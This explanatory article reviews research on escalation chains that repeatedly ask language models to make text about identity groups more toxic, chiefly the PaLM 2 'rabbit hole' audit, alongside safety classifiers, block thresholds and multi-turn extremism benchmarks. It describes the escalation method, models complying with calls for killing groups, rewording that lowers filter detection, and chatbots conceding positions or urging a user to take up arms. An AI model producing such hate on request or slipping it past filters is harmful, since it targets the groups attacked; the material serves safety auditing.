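# Escalating prompts that draw toxic text from language models, and whether safety classifiers catch it

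## Toxic text, safety training and content filters

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in large collections of text. Some of that text is abusive, so the models can write abuse too. One way researchers test how readily they do so is the escalation chain. A tester gives the model a short sentence about a group of people and asks for a more toxic version, then repeats the request with each new answer until something stops the chain. Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2024), ran such chains for 1,266 religious, national and ethnic groups. What testers can conclude from a chain depends on what they count as toxic and which safeguards were in place.

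### Toxicity, hate speech and dangerous speech

Many studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who labelled Perspective's training comments could mark one as toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone, although the published definition requires both. The paper also questions whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. In practice, researchers use "toxicity" more loosely to mean how rude, hateful or threatening a text is, as scored by people or a program.

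The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of who they are. This working definition does not cover attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders or the tenets of a faith. It is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one. Companies make roughly the same distinction. For example, OpenAI's moderation guide classifies hateful remarks about chess players as harassment because chess players are not a protected group.

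Susan Benesch, who coined the term "dangerous speech" and founded the Dangerous Speech Project, applies it to any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or join in violence against another group. Such speech often works through fear, for instance by telling people that a minority is about to attack them, and sometimes it never mentions the target. In an interview for The Markup's *the alarming rise of dangerous speech* (2023), Benesch described the definition as a prediction about what speech will do as it spreads.

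Invented examples show that toxic text, hate speech and speech that may lead to violence don't always overlap. "Whoever designed this car park is an idiot" is toxic but belongs to neither of the other categories. "Norlanders make charming neighbours, but you wouldn't let one near the accounts" contains no rude words, but would be hate speech if Norlanders were a real people. "The families across the river have been stocking up on fuel, and ours should be ready first" insults nobody. It may get people killed if a militia leader reads it out on a town's only radio station a week after a riot, but it is harmless in a novel. A program that sees only the sentence cannot tell those two cases apart.

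This matters because researchers often use a tool built for one of the three in place of a tool built for another. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They are most troubled when researchers ask a question about hate speech or model safety, answer it with the toxicity score, and never mention that the score measures something different.

### Refusals and filters

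Developers try to limit a model's worst output in two ways. The first is safety training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it is likely to respond to certain requests by writing a refusal, which it generates like any other text.

The other obstacle is a safety classifier, a separate program that scores text for one or more kinds of harm. It can score the request before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. A filter then acts on the score. When the filter on Google's Gemini API blocks something, the developer gets an error code instead of the blocked text, as Google's *Safety settings* explains. Microsoft's *default safety policies* describe a similar arrangement for prompts and answers, with a notice of which harm category triggered the block. OpenAI's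 moderation service returns separate scores for the request and the answer along with the generated text, and the developer decides how to act on them.

In a log of many thousands of exchanges, it is hard to tell a model's refusals from a filter's blocks. OpenAI warns that a refusal can itself set off a flag, since a model explaining why it won't discuss something usually mentions the subject. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) therefore detects refusals as a separate task, and when it finds one, it overrides the safety verdict on the answer to "safe". *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a commercial classifier on 970 requests, sorts every exchange into one of four outcomes: the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the request, or the filter blocked the answer. These are the right categories, but the test recognised refusals by searching for 14 fixed patterns,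 so it could have counted a refusal in other words as an answer. Tests of escalating prompts should also record refusals and blocks separately at each step, because a refusal is evidence about the model's training and a block is evidence about the filter.

### From a score to a block

A classifier produces a number or a level, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it is too high. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* describes one arrangement with three thresholds. Requests that score below 0.3 go straight to the model, and requests that score 0.9 or above are blocked. For requests in between, the model writes an answer, and the user sees it only if the classifier scores it below 0.5.

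Google's Gemini API rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The developer chooses the lowest level to block or turns the filter off, and it is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. According to an earlier edition of Google's *Safety settings*, from the time of its PaLM models, the default was to block toxic and derogatory content rated "low" or higher. Microsoft blocks text rated "medium" or higher by default, but its levels measure severity, so its "medium" is not equivalent to Google's. Microsoft's "low" level for hate includes stereotypes and prejudiced opinions, so the default setting lets them through.

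Wherever the threshold sits, the filter will make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful text that it misses, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Suppose a filter reads 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful, and its owner tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
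| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 870 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 815 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, here 60 out of 90 and 85 out of 170. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 60 and 85 out of 100. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 900 of these 1,000 texts correctly. F1 can also hide important differences, since the two thresholds in the table have the same F1 but would make very different products. At 0.2 the filter lets through 25 fewer harmful texts but stops 55 more harmless ones, so the better threshold depends on who will read the texts.

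A threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary. A score of 0.5 means an even chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often texts with those scores are harmful. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on filters for Arabic, found that two existing filter models achieved their best F1 at thresholds of 0.14 and 0.17.

All of these figures also depend on a prior decision about which texts are harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) finds that the precision and recall of several classifiers vary across public test sets, partly because the sets reflect different policies. Some policies allow borderline requests and rely on the model to answer them sensibly, while others block them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that giving classifiers an explicit definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of their verdicts but did not consistently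 improve their performance.

### Attacking a system and auditing it

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. Even if only one request in ten thousand draws out a threat, the developers have something to fix. A bias audit tests whether a system treats identity groups differently, and one such response is very little evidence of that. The auditor has to keep the request the same, change only the group, and compare the results. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw found a fault of this kind in early tests of Perspective, which scored harmless sentences as toxic merely because the speaker mentioned being gay.

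Dutta and colleagues describe their escalation study as both a bias audit and a stress test of a model's safeguards. It can be both, but the two claims need different evidence. One chain of escalating prompts is enough to show that a model can produce vicious text about some group, while showing that it treats one group worse than another takes many chains that differ only in the group named.

### Two earlier tests

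The modern way of measuring toxic output comes largely from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn equally from four bands of Perspective score, and cut each in half. Five language models of the time continued each opening 25 times, and continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more counted as toxic. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of toxic openings and, more surprisingly, for 50% of harmless ones. Even a model trained to write like Wikipedia did so for 44% of harmless openings.

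Three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-2's continuations by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for text written by people. They also warned that Perspective relies on words that often signal toxicity and misses subtler prejudice. A worse problem, found later, is that Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the same openings, the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

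The test doesn't measure escalation because all 25 continuations start from the same opening. They show how toxic the worst of a model's samples can be, but not whether its text becomes more toxic when it builds on its own output. The models also only continued text and had not been trained to refuse, so the results provide no evidence about refusals.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied subtler prejudice. They gave GPT-3 example sentences about a group and had it write more like them, producing 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half hostile and half harmless. About 98% contain no slur or swearword. For 14,174 of the statements, they also steered the model towards text that a classifier would misjudge.

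In a trial on 250 statements, the steered ones fooled the classifier 26.4% of the time and the ordinary ones 16.8%. Human ratings suggest that steering had often made the text milder, rather than teaching the model to hide hatred. When the examples were hostile, people gave the steered statements an average of 2.97 on a five-point scale of offensiveness and the ordinary ones 3.75. A classifier that scores milder text as milder is working correctly.

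ToxiGen also provides little evidence about repeated requests. Each statement stands alone, and the researchers fixed the target group in advance, so a model could not drift to new targets over a series of steps. The steering favoured text that a classifier gets wrong, whereas an escalation chain makes the text harsher, whether or not a filter would catch it.

### How such tests hold up now

Both works are still used as benchmarks, meaning standard tests for comparing models, and their measures are also still in use. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies the worst-case score and the toxicity rate from RealToxicityPrompts to newer open models, and reports a rate above 98% for Mistral 7B when the prompt is toxic. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B a sample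 of the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and got a rate of 5.9%. The prompts, the counting rules and perhaps the versions of the model differ between the two studies, so a model's toxicity rate means little without a description of the test set-up.

To measure this fragility, Gugg and colleagues ran five models, all fairly old by now, through RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and two sets of harmful requests called HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, changing one thing at a time. They first asked the models to summarise each input instead of responding to it directly. On ToxiGen's hostile statements, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs that the classifier labelled toxic rose from 1.5% to 29%, but on HarmBench, Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 89% to 13%. Some of the rise on ToxiGen may not reflect a flaw in the models, because the instructions asked for faithful summaries, and a faithful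 summary of a hateful sentence contains hateful content.

Gugg and colleagues next had another model rewrite the inputs in the language of finance, sport, social media or chemical engineering. Perspective then flagged fewer outputs in all four settings. They take this as a sign that specialist vocabulary makes harm harder for the classifier to detect, although the rewriting could also have softened the inputs.

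In their last comparison, they passed every output through all four benchmarks' classifiers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Of 24 comparisons, 22 came out below 0.2, and the highest was 0.38. Some disagreement is appropriate because the classifiers were designed to detect somewhat different things. Polite instructions for a crime, for example, are harmful but not rude. Still, a result scored by one classifier may not hold under another. No model in these set-ups was given its own last answer and asked to make it worse.

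## How the escalation audit works and what it found

Dutta and colleagues built their test, which they call the "toxicity rabbit hole", around that missing step. They designed it for PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023 and used in Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. Google gave researchers free access to PaLM 2, let them adjust the filter, and returned safety ratings along with the model's answers. The team estimated that the same experiments on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have cost more than $30,000. They chose PaLM 2 for convenience, so the choice is not evidence that it was worse than its rivals.

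### One chain from start to finish

A chain begins with a stereotype about one identity group. The researchers used two for every group, one saying that its members are nice people and one saying that they are not. Each request tells the model to make the text more toxic, and each answer becomes the text in the next request. The model can edit the text, add to it or write something new. It can also bring in other groups, though the instruction doesn't suggest any.

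In each request, the model sees its latest text but no conversation history. If t₀ is the starting stereotype, t₁ depends only on t₀, t₂ depends only on t₁, and so on. A long chain therefore can't work through the cumulative effect of many conversation turns, and anything that builds up has to be in the text itself.

A chain ended when Google's filter blocked it or when the model returned exactly the same text as at an earlier step. The filter rated each request and its answer together for six kinds of content: dangerous, derogatory, medical, sexual, toxic and violent. Dutta and colleagues set it to block only when at least one of the six ratings was "high", which they describe as its weakest limit.

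The depth of a chain is the number of steps the model completes before either of these things happens. If the first two requests produce new text and the filter blocks the third, the depth is 2. Depth alone doesn't measure harm, since a chain can be deep because the filter misses vicious text or because the model's text stays mild for many steps.

Neither stopping rule mentions refusals. Read literally, the rules would make a refusal by PaLM 2 the next input, and the chain would continue until the model repeated the refusal word for word or the filter intervened. The paper doesn't report how often PaLM 2 refused in words, so its depth figures reflect the model and the filter together.

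### The groups and the settings

Dutta and colleagues wanted to cover far more groups than the 13 in ToxiGen. They used 193 nationalities from the countries that the United Nations recognises, 1,023 ethnic groups compiled from a 2003 study by the political scientist James Fearon, Wikipedia and other references, and 50 religions suggested by PaLM 2 itself, for a total of 1,266 groups. The starting sentences are bland because they have to fit any of these groups. A sentence about niceness does, but one about greed or a gift for mathematics would already carry a stereotype of some particular group.

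The researchers ran each starting sentence under 30 combinations of two settings, temperature and top-k, which affect how a model picks its next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model gives every possible token a probability, and a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, which makes the model's choices more predictable. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

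Top-k keeps only the k most likely candidates before the model picks one. With k = 2, it removes the 10% candidate in the example, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%.

The study combined six temperatures from 0 to 1 with five values of k from 20 to 100, giving 30 combinations and 1,266 × 2 × 30 = 75,960 runs. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which every value of k keeps, so five of the 30 combinations should produce much the same chain. Average depth varied only slightly across the settings. Chains were shortest at a temperature of 0 and at k = 40, which were Google's defaults, so a developer who kept them would have seen slightly shorter chains than the study's averages.

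At temperature 0, a repeated text guarantees an endless loop, because the same input always gets the same answer. At higher temperatures, the model might have written something new on the next try, so stopping at a repeat keeps the experiment finite but can understate how far the chain would have gone.

### How far the chains went

In 70,477 of the 75,960 runs, or 93%, PaLM 2 produced at least one text that the researchers count as a toxic expansion of its input. The paper describes no separate test that every one of these texts was toxic, so the figure is closer to the share of runs in which the first request got through and came back with a rewrite. The mean depth was 5.1 steps, and it varied with the kind of group in the starting stereotype:

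| Starting group | Groups | Runs | Mean depth | First requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 50 | 3,000 | 3.53 | 23.8% |
| Nationalities | 193 | 11,580 | 5.01 | 10.75% |
| Ethnic groups | 1,023 | 61,380 | 5.21 | 5.41% |

The overall mean mostly reflects ethnic groups, which account for 81% of the runs. Religions had the shortest chains, and the filter blocked their first requests more than four times as often as those for ethnic groups. If the averages count chains blocked at the first request as depth 0, the remaining chains averaged about 4.6 steps for religions, 5.6 for nationalities and 5.5 for ethnic groups. Blocks at the first request would then explain about half of the gap in average chain length between religions and ethnic groups.

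The percentages also imply that the filter blocked about 5,280 first requests in all, but 5,483 runs produced no toxic expansion. The other 200 or so must have failed for another reason, perhaps because PaLM 2 returned the starting sentence unchanged.

The first request provides the study's cleanest comparison for a bias audit, because PaLM 2 has received the same two sentences and the same instruction for every group, with only the name changed. By the next step the texts have diverged, and a chain that began with one religion may contain attacks on three other groups.

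It is harder to tell what triggered the filter. The researchers found that a request alone could cause a block. When they asked PaLM 2 only whether certain social media posts were in English, they got no answer. In other cases, the same starting sentence was blocked at one sampling setting but not at another, which suggests that the model's answer was the trigger. The high block rate for religions could therefore mean that PaLM 2 wrote worse things about them, that the filter was more sensitive to their names, or both. Many of the 1,023 ethnic groups are minorities, some little known outside their own region, and a classifier may have had few examples of abuse aimed at them to learn from.

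### Changing the request

The audit used one fixed instruction, so its results could have been a quirk of the wording. The researchers therefore wrote a second version with a more neutral term for the groups under attack. They then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, paraphrase each version five times. PaLM 2 produced similar material under all ten paraphrases.

The researchers also varied the starting point. They took five stereotypes for each of eight groups from ToxiGen, many of them openly hostile, and PaLM 2 made these more toxic too. It still wrote an attack when they gave it only the name of a group. Chains that began with American political parties, vegans or climate activists also turned abusive, although these groups are outside the three categories in the main study.

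Another check removed the permission to add groups, which could be read as an invitation to extend the abuse to more of them. PaLM 2 then added new groups less often, but still did so in several chains.

The researchers describe these checks and give examples, but they don't report depths or block rates. The checks are good evidence that PaLM 2's compliance did not depend on one phrasing. The mean depth might still have been 3 or 8 under a different instruction. A shift of that size would not be surprising, because toxicity rates changed a lot when Gugg and colleagues changed the task they set their models. Every version also asked for more toxic text, so the checks don't measure how often PaLM 2 would have attacked these groups in answer to an ordinary question.

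### Other models

Dutta and colleagues next ran chains on nine open models, which anyone can download: Alpaca, Dolly, Guanaco, Mistral, MPT, Tulu, Vicuna, WizardLM and Zephyr. These models are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team puts PaLM 2 at 340 billion. All nine open models wrote severe abuse aimed at identity groups.

The chains, including PaLM 2's, produced a dataset of 1,344,391 responses. The responses total about 460 million tokens, or roughly 340 each, so the models typically turned a sentence of a few words into a paragraph or more. If PaLM 2's runs averaged 5.1 steps, they supplied about 390,000 of the responses, and the open models supplied the rest.

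The nine open models had no adjustable filter like Google's, so their chains tested only whether the models' own training would prevent an abusive answer. This was a narrower test than the one on PaLM 2. Without a filter, no block could end a chain, and the published paper doesn't report how deep the chains went for these models. The results show that the models complied, but they can't be used to rank the models against PaLM 2 or each other.

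The researchers gave the models some of the harmful requests in Do-Not-Answer to check that they sometimes refuse, since compliance from a model that never refuses would be unremarkable. Each model declined at least one request. This is a weak test, because a model that refused only one request in fifty could pass it.

Two other models, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model Llama 2, resisted the escalation test. Dutta and colleagues mention this in a footnote that calls both models robust but gives no figures. The result deserved more room because it is evidence that some models of the same generation could withstand the chain, including one that was open, like the nine that complied.

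In a January 2024 summary of the work by Dutta and colleagues, senior team member Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh anticipates the objection that the method may not work on GPT-4. KhudaBukhsh replies that a single unsafe model is enough for malicious users who find out how to exploit it. This is a fair point about misuse, because anyone who wants abusive text will choose a model that produces it, but it is less convincing as a claim about how language models behave in general.

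*How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later open models from Meta (Llama 2 and Llama 3) and Google (two generations of Gemma) also resisted the escalation test. Of the five open models it covers, only the original Mistral 7B complied. The researchers compare auditing to a game of cat and mouse, in which developers fix each weakness that auditors find. They therefore propose a method that measures how strongly a model associates hostile descriptions with particular groups, without requiring the model to write anything abusive.

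However, the paper doesn't describe how Llama 3 and Gemma 2 responded in the escalation test, so they did not necessarily refuse. In a fill-in-the-blank test from the same paper, Llama 3 repeated the prompt and Gemma 2 returned an empty answer, and the researchers counted both as not complying. Safety training could cause either response, but so could a failure to follow the instruction. The newest of the five models dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

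### Google's response and the missing model

The researchers told Google what they had found. According to the 2024 paper, Google has added stronger guardrails since the study. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where all four researchers worked, goes further, saying that Google has fixed the problems they identified. Both accounts come from the researchers' side, and neither includes before-and-after figures or makes clear whether Google retrained the model, improved the classifier or changed what the filter did with its ratings. Rerunning the original chains would have answered much of this, but the paper doesn't include a rerun.

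Nobody can now run the audit on PaLM, because Google has retired the model. Dutta and colleagues published the final version of their paper in August 2024, and on 15 August Google shut down the PaLM API, the service through which outside developers sent requests to the model. PaLM models remained available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI applications, until 9 October, according to the forum thread *Issue running Bison-@001 Model on my own Vertex AI set-up*. Google's *PaLM (decommissioned)* still documents the format of a request, including the field for safety settings.

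Mistral 7B is an open model, so anyone with its files can repeat the chains on the same model that the researchers tested. PaLM 2 ran only on Google's computers. The researchers controlled the request, the filter's threshold and the sampling settings, but Google controlled the model and the classifier behind the ratings and could change either one at any time. Even before the shutdown, a second team that followed the published procedure might have been testing a different system.

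Such changes can happen without any action by the user. Google Cloud told customers of Dialogflow, its tool for building chatbots, that features running on a PaLM model would switch automatically to a Gemini model. One of those features was due to switch on 15 June 2024, so someone who tested it in May and again in July would have tested two different models.

Dutta and colleagues list "APIs as moving targets" among their concerns. They write that they would be relieved to see the filter catch more of the texts it had let through, even though their audit would then be impossible to reproduce. Any audit that persuades a company to fix its product has the same problem. Arka Dutta, one of the two lead researchers, told RIT that the method could become standard practice for measuring guardrails. For that to happen with commercial services, companies would have to keep old versions of the model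 and the filter available to auditors, or at least rerun the chains themselves before and after each change and publish the results.

Other researchers can still score the saved responses with new classifiers, count the groups attacked in them, and check the team's reading of them. They can't draw new samples from PaLM 2, try another instruction on it, or supply the depth figures missing from the checks. The dataset also lacks the responses that ended PaLM 2's chains by triggering the filter, because Google's service withheld blocked text. Researchers can therefore look for false negatives among the responses that got through, but they can't tell how many of the blocked ones were false positives.

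## Whether gradual escalation is what gets past refusals

Dutta and colleagues compare their method to the fable of the frog that would jump out of boiling water but stays in a pan that warms slowly. They wanted to find text that a model might not write outright but would write after a series of nudges. Gradual escalation explains PaLM 2's behaviour only if the model would have refused a direct request for the worst text, and if it accepted each step because the new text was only slightly worse than the old. The audit didn't test the first condition, and its examples are hard to reconcile with the second.

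### Asking outright

A researcher could test the first premise by taking the harshest text in a chain, asking for something equally harsh in a single request, and counting the refusals. Dutta and colleagues ran no such comparison. They came closest in the side experiment where they gave PaLM 2 the name of a group and no stereotype. In the example they print, the model's first answer, with no gradual escalation before it, accuses a religious group of genocide and calls it a threat to world peace. However, one example doesn't show how often this happens, and the request still asked for more toxic text rather than for that particular accusation.

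They also contrast the chains with Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests across twelve categories of harm. The open models declined some of these requests yet wrote severe abuse in the chains, which the researchers take as a sign that existing safety evaluations are limited. But the two tests differ in subject as well as method, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of gradual escalation. A model may refuse to help with one kind of harm while readily producing another, whether the request is direct or gradual.

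Gradual steps were clearly not enough on their own, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same procedure.

### How big the steps were

In the example that illustrates the method, the chain starts with the claim that members of a group are not nice. PaLM 2's first answer already calls for killing them, so most of the escalation happens in one step. Its second answer calls for exterminating another group as well.

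Other evidence suggests that this example is not an isolated case. Dutta and colleagues compared the first-step texts about countries on each continent with those about countries elsewhere, and listed the 20 words whose frequency differed most. A word for mass killing made the list for two continents. They measured the difference by subtracting one frequency from the other, so a very rare word is unlikely to have ranked that high. They also remark on how fast the model turned to physical violence, although they had deliberately kept violence out of the starting stereotypes.

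Later steps may have escalated less. The researchers read the output and found that each step either added new targets or sharpened the attack on an existing one. But they didn't score severity at each step, so the paper doesn't show whether a typical text at step five was much worse than one at step two.

### Every request starts afresh

PaLM 2 received no conversation history, so earlier steps could affect its response only through the text they produced. By the fifth step, the model received a paragraph of abuse and an instruction to make it worse. It would have been exactly as likely to comply if someone had submitted the same paragraph and instruction, with the same settings, without the earlier steps.

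The last step of every chain is therefore also a direct request, for a more toxic version of an already toxic text. The earlier steps supply that text, so the user doesn't have to write it. This helps someone who wants a lot of abusive text with little effort, but it doesn't make the model less likely to refuse.

Models may treat editing differently from composing. Safety training might teach a model to refuse when someone asks it to write an attack on a group, but do less to stop it from "improving" an attack it is given. Gugg and colleagues found that toxicity rates changed a great deal when they merely asked for summaries, so such an effect is plausible. A chain also gives the model several attempts. Someone who sends five direct requests will usually get something more toxic than someone who sends one, so a fair comparison would allow chains and direct requests the same number of attempts.

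Google's filter had no memory either. It compared each request and answer with a fixed threshold, never with the previous step, so escalating in small increments did not help prompts get past it.

### What the depth figures imply

A rough check using the published averages suggests that later steps were harder to get through than the first. If every request had the same chance p of being blocked, a chain would complete an average of (1 − p)/p steps before a block. The mean of 5.21 steps for ethnic groups would then imply a block rate of about 16%, but the filter blocked only 5.41% of first requests for these groups.

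A constant block rate therefore doesn't fit. At 5.41% throughout, chains would have averaged about 17.5 steps. Differences among the groups can't explain the mismatch, because they would make the expected average even higher. If half the groups had a constant block rate of 2% and the other half 8.82%, the overall rate at the first request would still be 5.41%, but chains would average almost 30 steps, because the groups with the 2% rate would produce very long ones.

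A better model uses the observed block rate, b, for the first request and assumes that every later step has the same chance, q, of ending the chain. A share 1 − b of chains gets past the first request, and these average 1/q steps in total, so the mean depth is (1 − b)/q if blocked first requests count as chains of depth 0. The paper doesn't specify whether its averages include those chains. If they don't, q is 1 divided by the mean.

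| Starting group | First requests blocked | Constant rate implied by mean depth | Later steps, if depth-0 chains count | Later steps, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 23.8% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| Nationalities | 10.75% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Ethnic groups | 5.41% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 19.2% |

For ethnic groups, the chance that a chain ended at a given later step was more than three times the chance that the filter blocked the first request. For religions, there was little change. The risk at later steps looks fairly similar across the three categories, especially if the averages include depth-0 chains, even though the first-request rates differ by a factor of more than four. The name of the group may have mattered most at the start, when the text contained little else, with the filter later reacting to the abuse itself. If so, the filter did respond to the escalation,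 though it still let through about four steps in five.

But chains could also end when the model repeated an earlier text, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. If the filter's block rate for ethnic groups stayed at 5.41%, repeats would have to account for about 70% of the endings after the first step. That seems high, but the published figures don't rule it out. Some of the repeats may have been refusals. The calculation also assumes the same rate at every later step, but the real rate could have climbed from 10% to 40% or peaked at the second request.

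Even with a precise block rate, it would be unclear what a chain's depth means, because a deep chain can result from either a lax filter or mild text, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. A chain with eight steps of sneers about a group's cooking has the same depth as one that calls for violence in all eight steps without being blocked, but only the first resembles gradual escalation.

### Rewriting without a push

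Experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next, provide good evidence that without nudging, a model's text does not become nastier just because the model repeatedly reworks its own output.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 texts written by people, with a neutral instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each answer became the next input, for 50 steps, and they ran every combination of model, text and task five times, for 1,800 chains in all. As in the escalation audit, the model received only the instruction and the latest text. The starting texts had a wide range of toxicity scores, but the scores fell very quickly to almost zero.

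To describe such drift, the researchers fitted a straight line to each set of chains: final score = I + s × starting score. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the score toward a fixed point at I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 minus the absolute value of s. With invented values of I = 0.01 and s = 0.1, a text that starts with a toxicity of 0.8 ends at 0.09. A second chain would bring it down to 0.019, and further chains would bring it close to 0.011. The strength here is 0.9, so the starting text hardly affects the outcome. Toxicity had stronger attractors than positivity, difficulty and length, the other three properties in the study.

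Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and often to decline harmful ones, explains only part of this. Perez and colleagues compared two of the models with the base versions they were trained from. Training seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity but did not much change where the chains ended up. The results also held with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions. However, the toxicity classifier measures rude and disrespectful language, so polite prejudice could have persisted through all 50 steps without raising the score.

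The models included an instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B, from the same family as one of the models that wrote severe abuse for Dutta and colleagues. Neutral requests produced harmless text and repeated demands for toxicity produced hate, so the instruction is the obvious cause of the escalation. Half of the audit's chains even began with a compliment. Dutta and colleagues could check whether chains that began with "nice" and "not nice" ended up equally toxic by fitting the same line to their saved texts.

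*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on simulating societies with language models, has a design that would suit such an audit. It runs 300 telephone-game chains of 15 steps each with GPT-3.5. A third of the chains use an instruction to pass the message on accurately, a third to simply pass it on, and a third to pass it on inaccurately, with everything else kept the same. An escalation audit could ask for a more toxic version, a plain rewrite or a less toxic version, and measure how much of the change in toxicity came from the request.

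Telephone experiments support a more modest argument for testing in chains. On one task, Perez and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine. A developer who tested only the first answer would have picked the more toxic model for a product that rewrites its own text repeatedly.

### Conversations that keep their history

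The frog comparison makes more sense for an ordinary chatbot conversation, where the model receives its own earlier answers along with each new message. Language models write what fits the text so far, and a fifth compliant answer fits well after four others. Many chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear. A long conversation could therefore make the model less likely to refuse, which PaLM 2's separate requests could not do.

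Several groups have tested chatbots in longer conversations about hate and extremism. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, built a benchmark called Elevate with Digital Public Square. Windeler and Rice, who helped create Elevate, justify its long conversations in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* by citing studies in which safeguards broke down over many turns. Experts on extremism check the scenarios for realism, a simulated user then talks to the chatbot, and human and AI judges score the whole conversation.

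In an interview for The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice described the results of testing 11 chatbots with simulated users. Some users look for information, which tests whether the chatbot refuses when it should. Others bring a grievance, which tests whether it endorses or introduces ideas closely linked to violent extremism. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges give it a failing grade. The judges also considered whether it directed troubled users to professional help, but their judgments on this were too inconsistent to count towards the pass rate. The top models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, almost never escalated a grievance, while some smaller and open models did worse.

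If conversation length alone were enough to erode safeguards, the top models should have shown more signs of it. But Elevate's users don't ask for a more extreme version of the last answer. The benchmark mainly measures whether a chatbot escalates without being told to, which is a different failure from PaLM 2's compliance with such requests.

Paul Ash, also of the Foundation, argues in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* that much of the real harm happens in longer conversations. He may well be right, but that wouldn't prove that length causes the harm. Someone with a serious grievance is likely to talk longer than someone who wants a recipe, and might get the same bad answer in the first minute.

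Two cases from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) illustrate the difference. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, the companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded points in an argument about feminism and after ten exchanges said it would no longer defend feminism, so its position changed during the conversation. Another chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, told a user who feared crime by migrants to take up arms. Arya gave this advice several exchanges in, but might have given it at once.

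Overall rates have the same problem. At McGill University, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran 420 multi-turn attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI across six categories of harm, and 145 of the attacks (35%) ended with the full harmful content. That figure combines systems that almost always refused with others that did much worse, and without single-message attacks for comparison, there is no way to tell how many would have succeeded with one message. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. Its overall scores, as reported in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, ranged from 21 out of 100 for Grok to 80 for Claude. The scores combine single questions with long conversations,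 which hides any effect of length.

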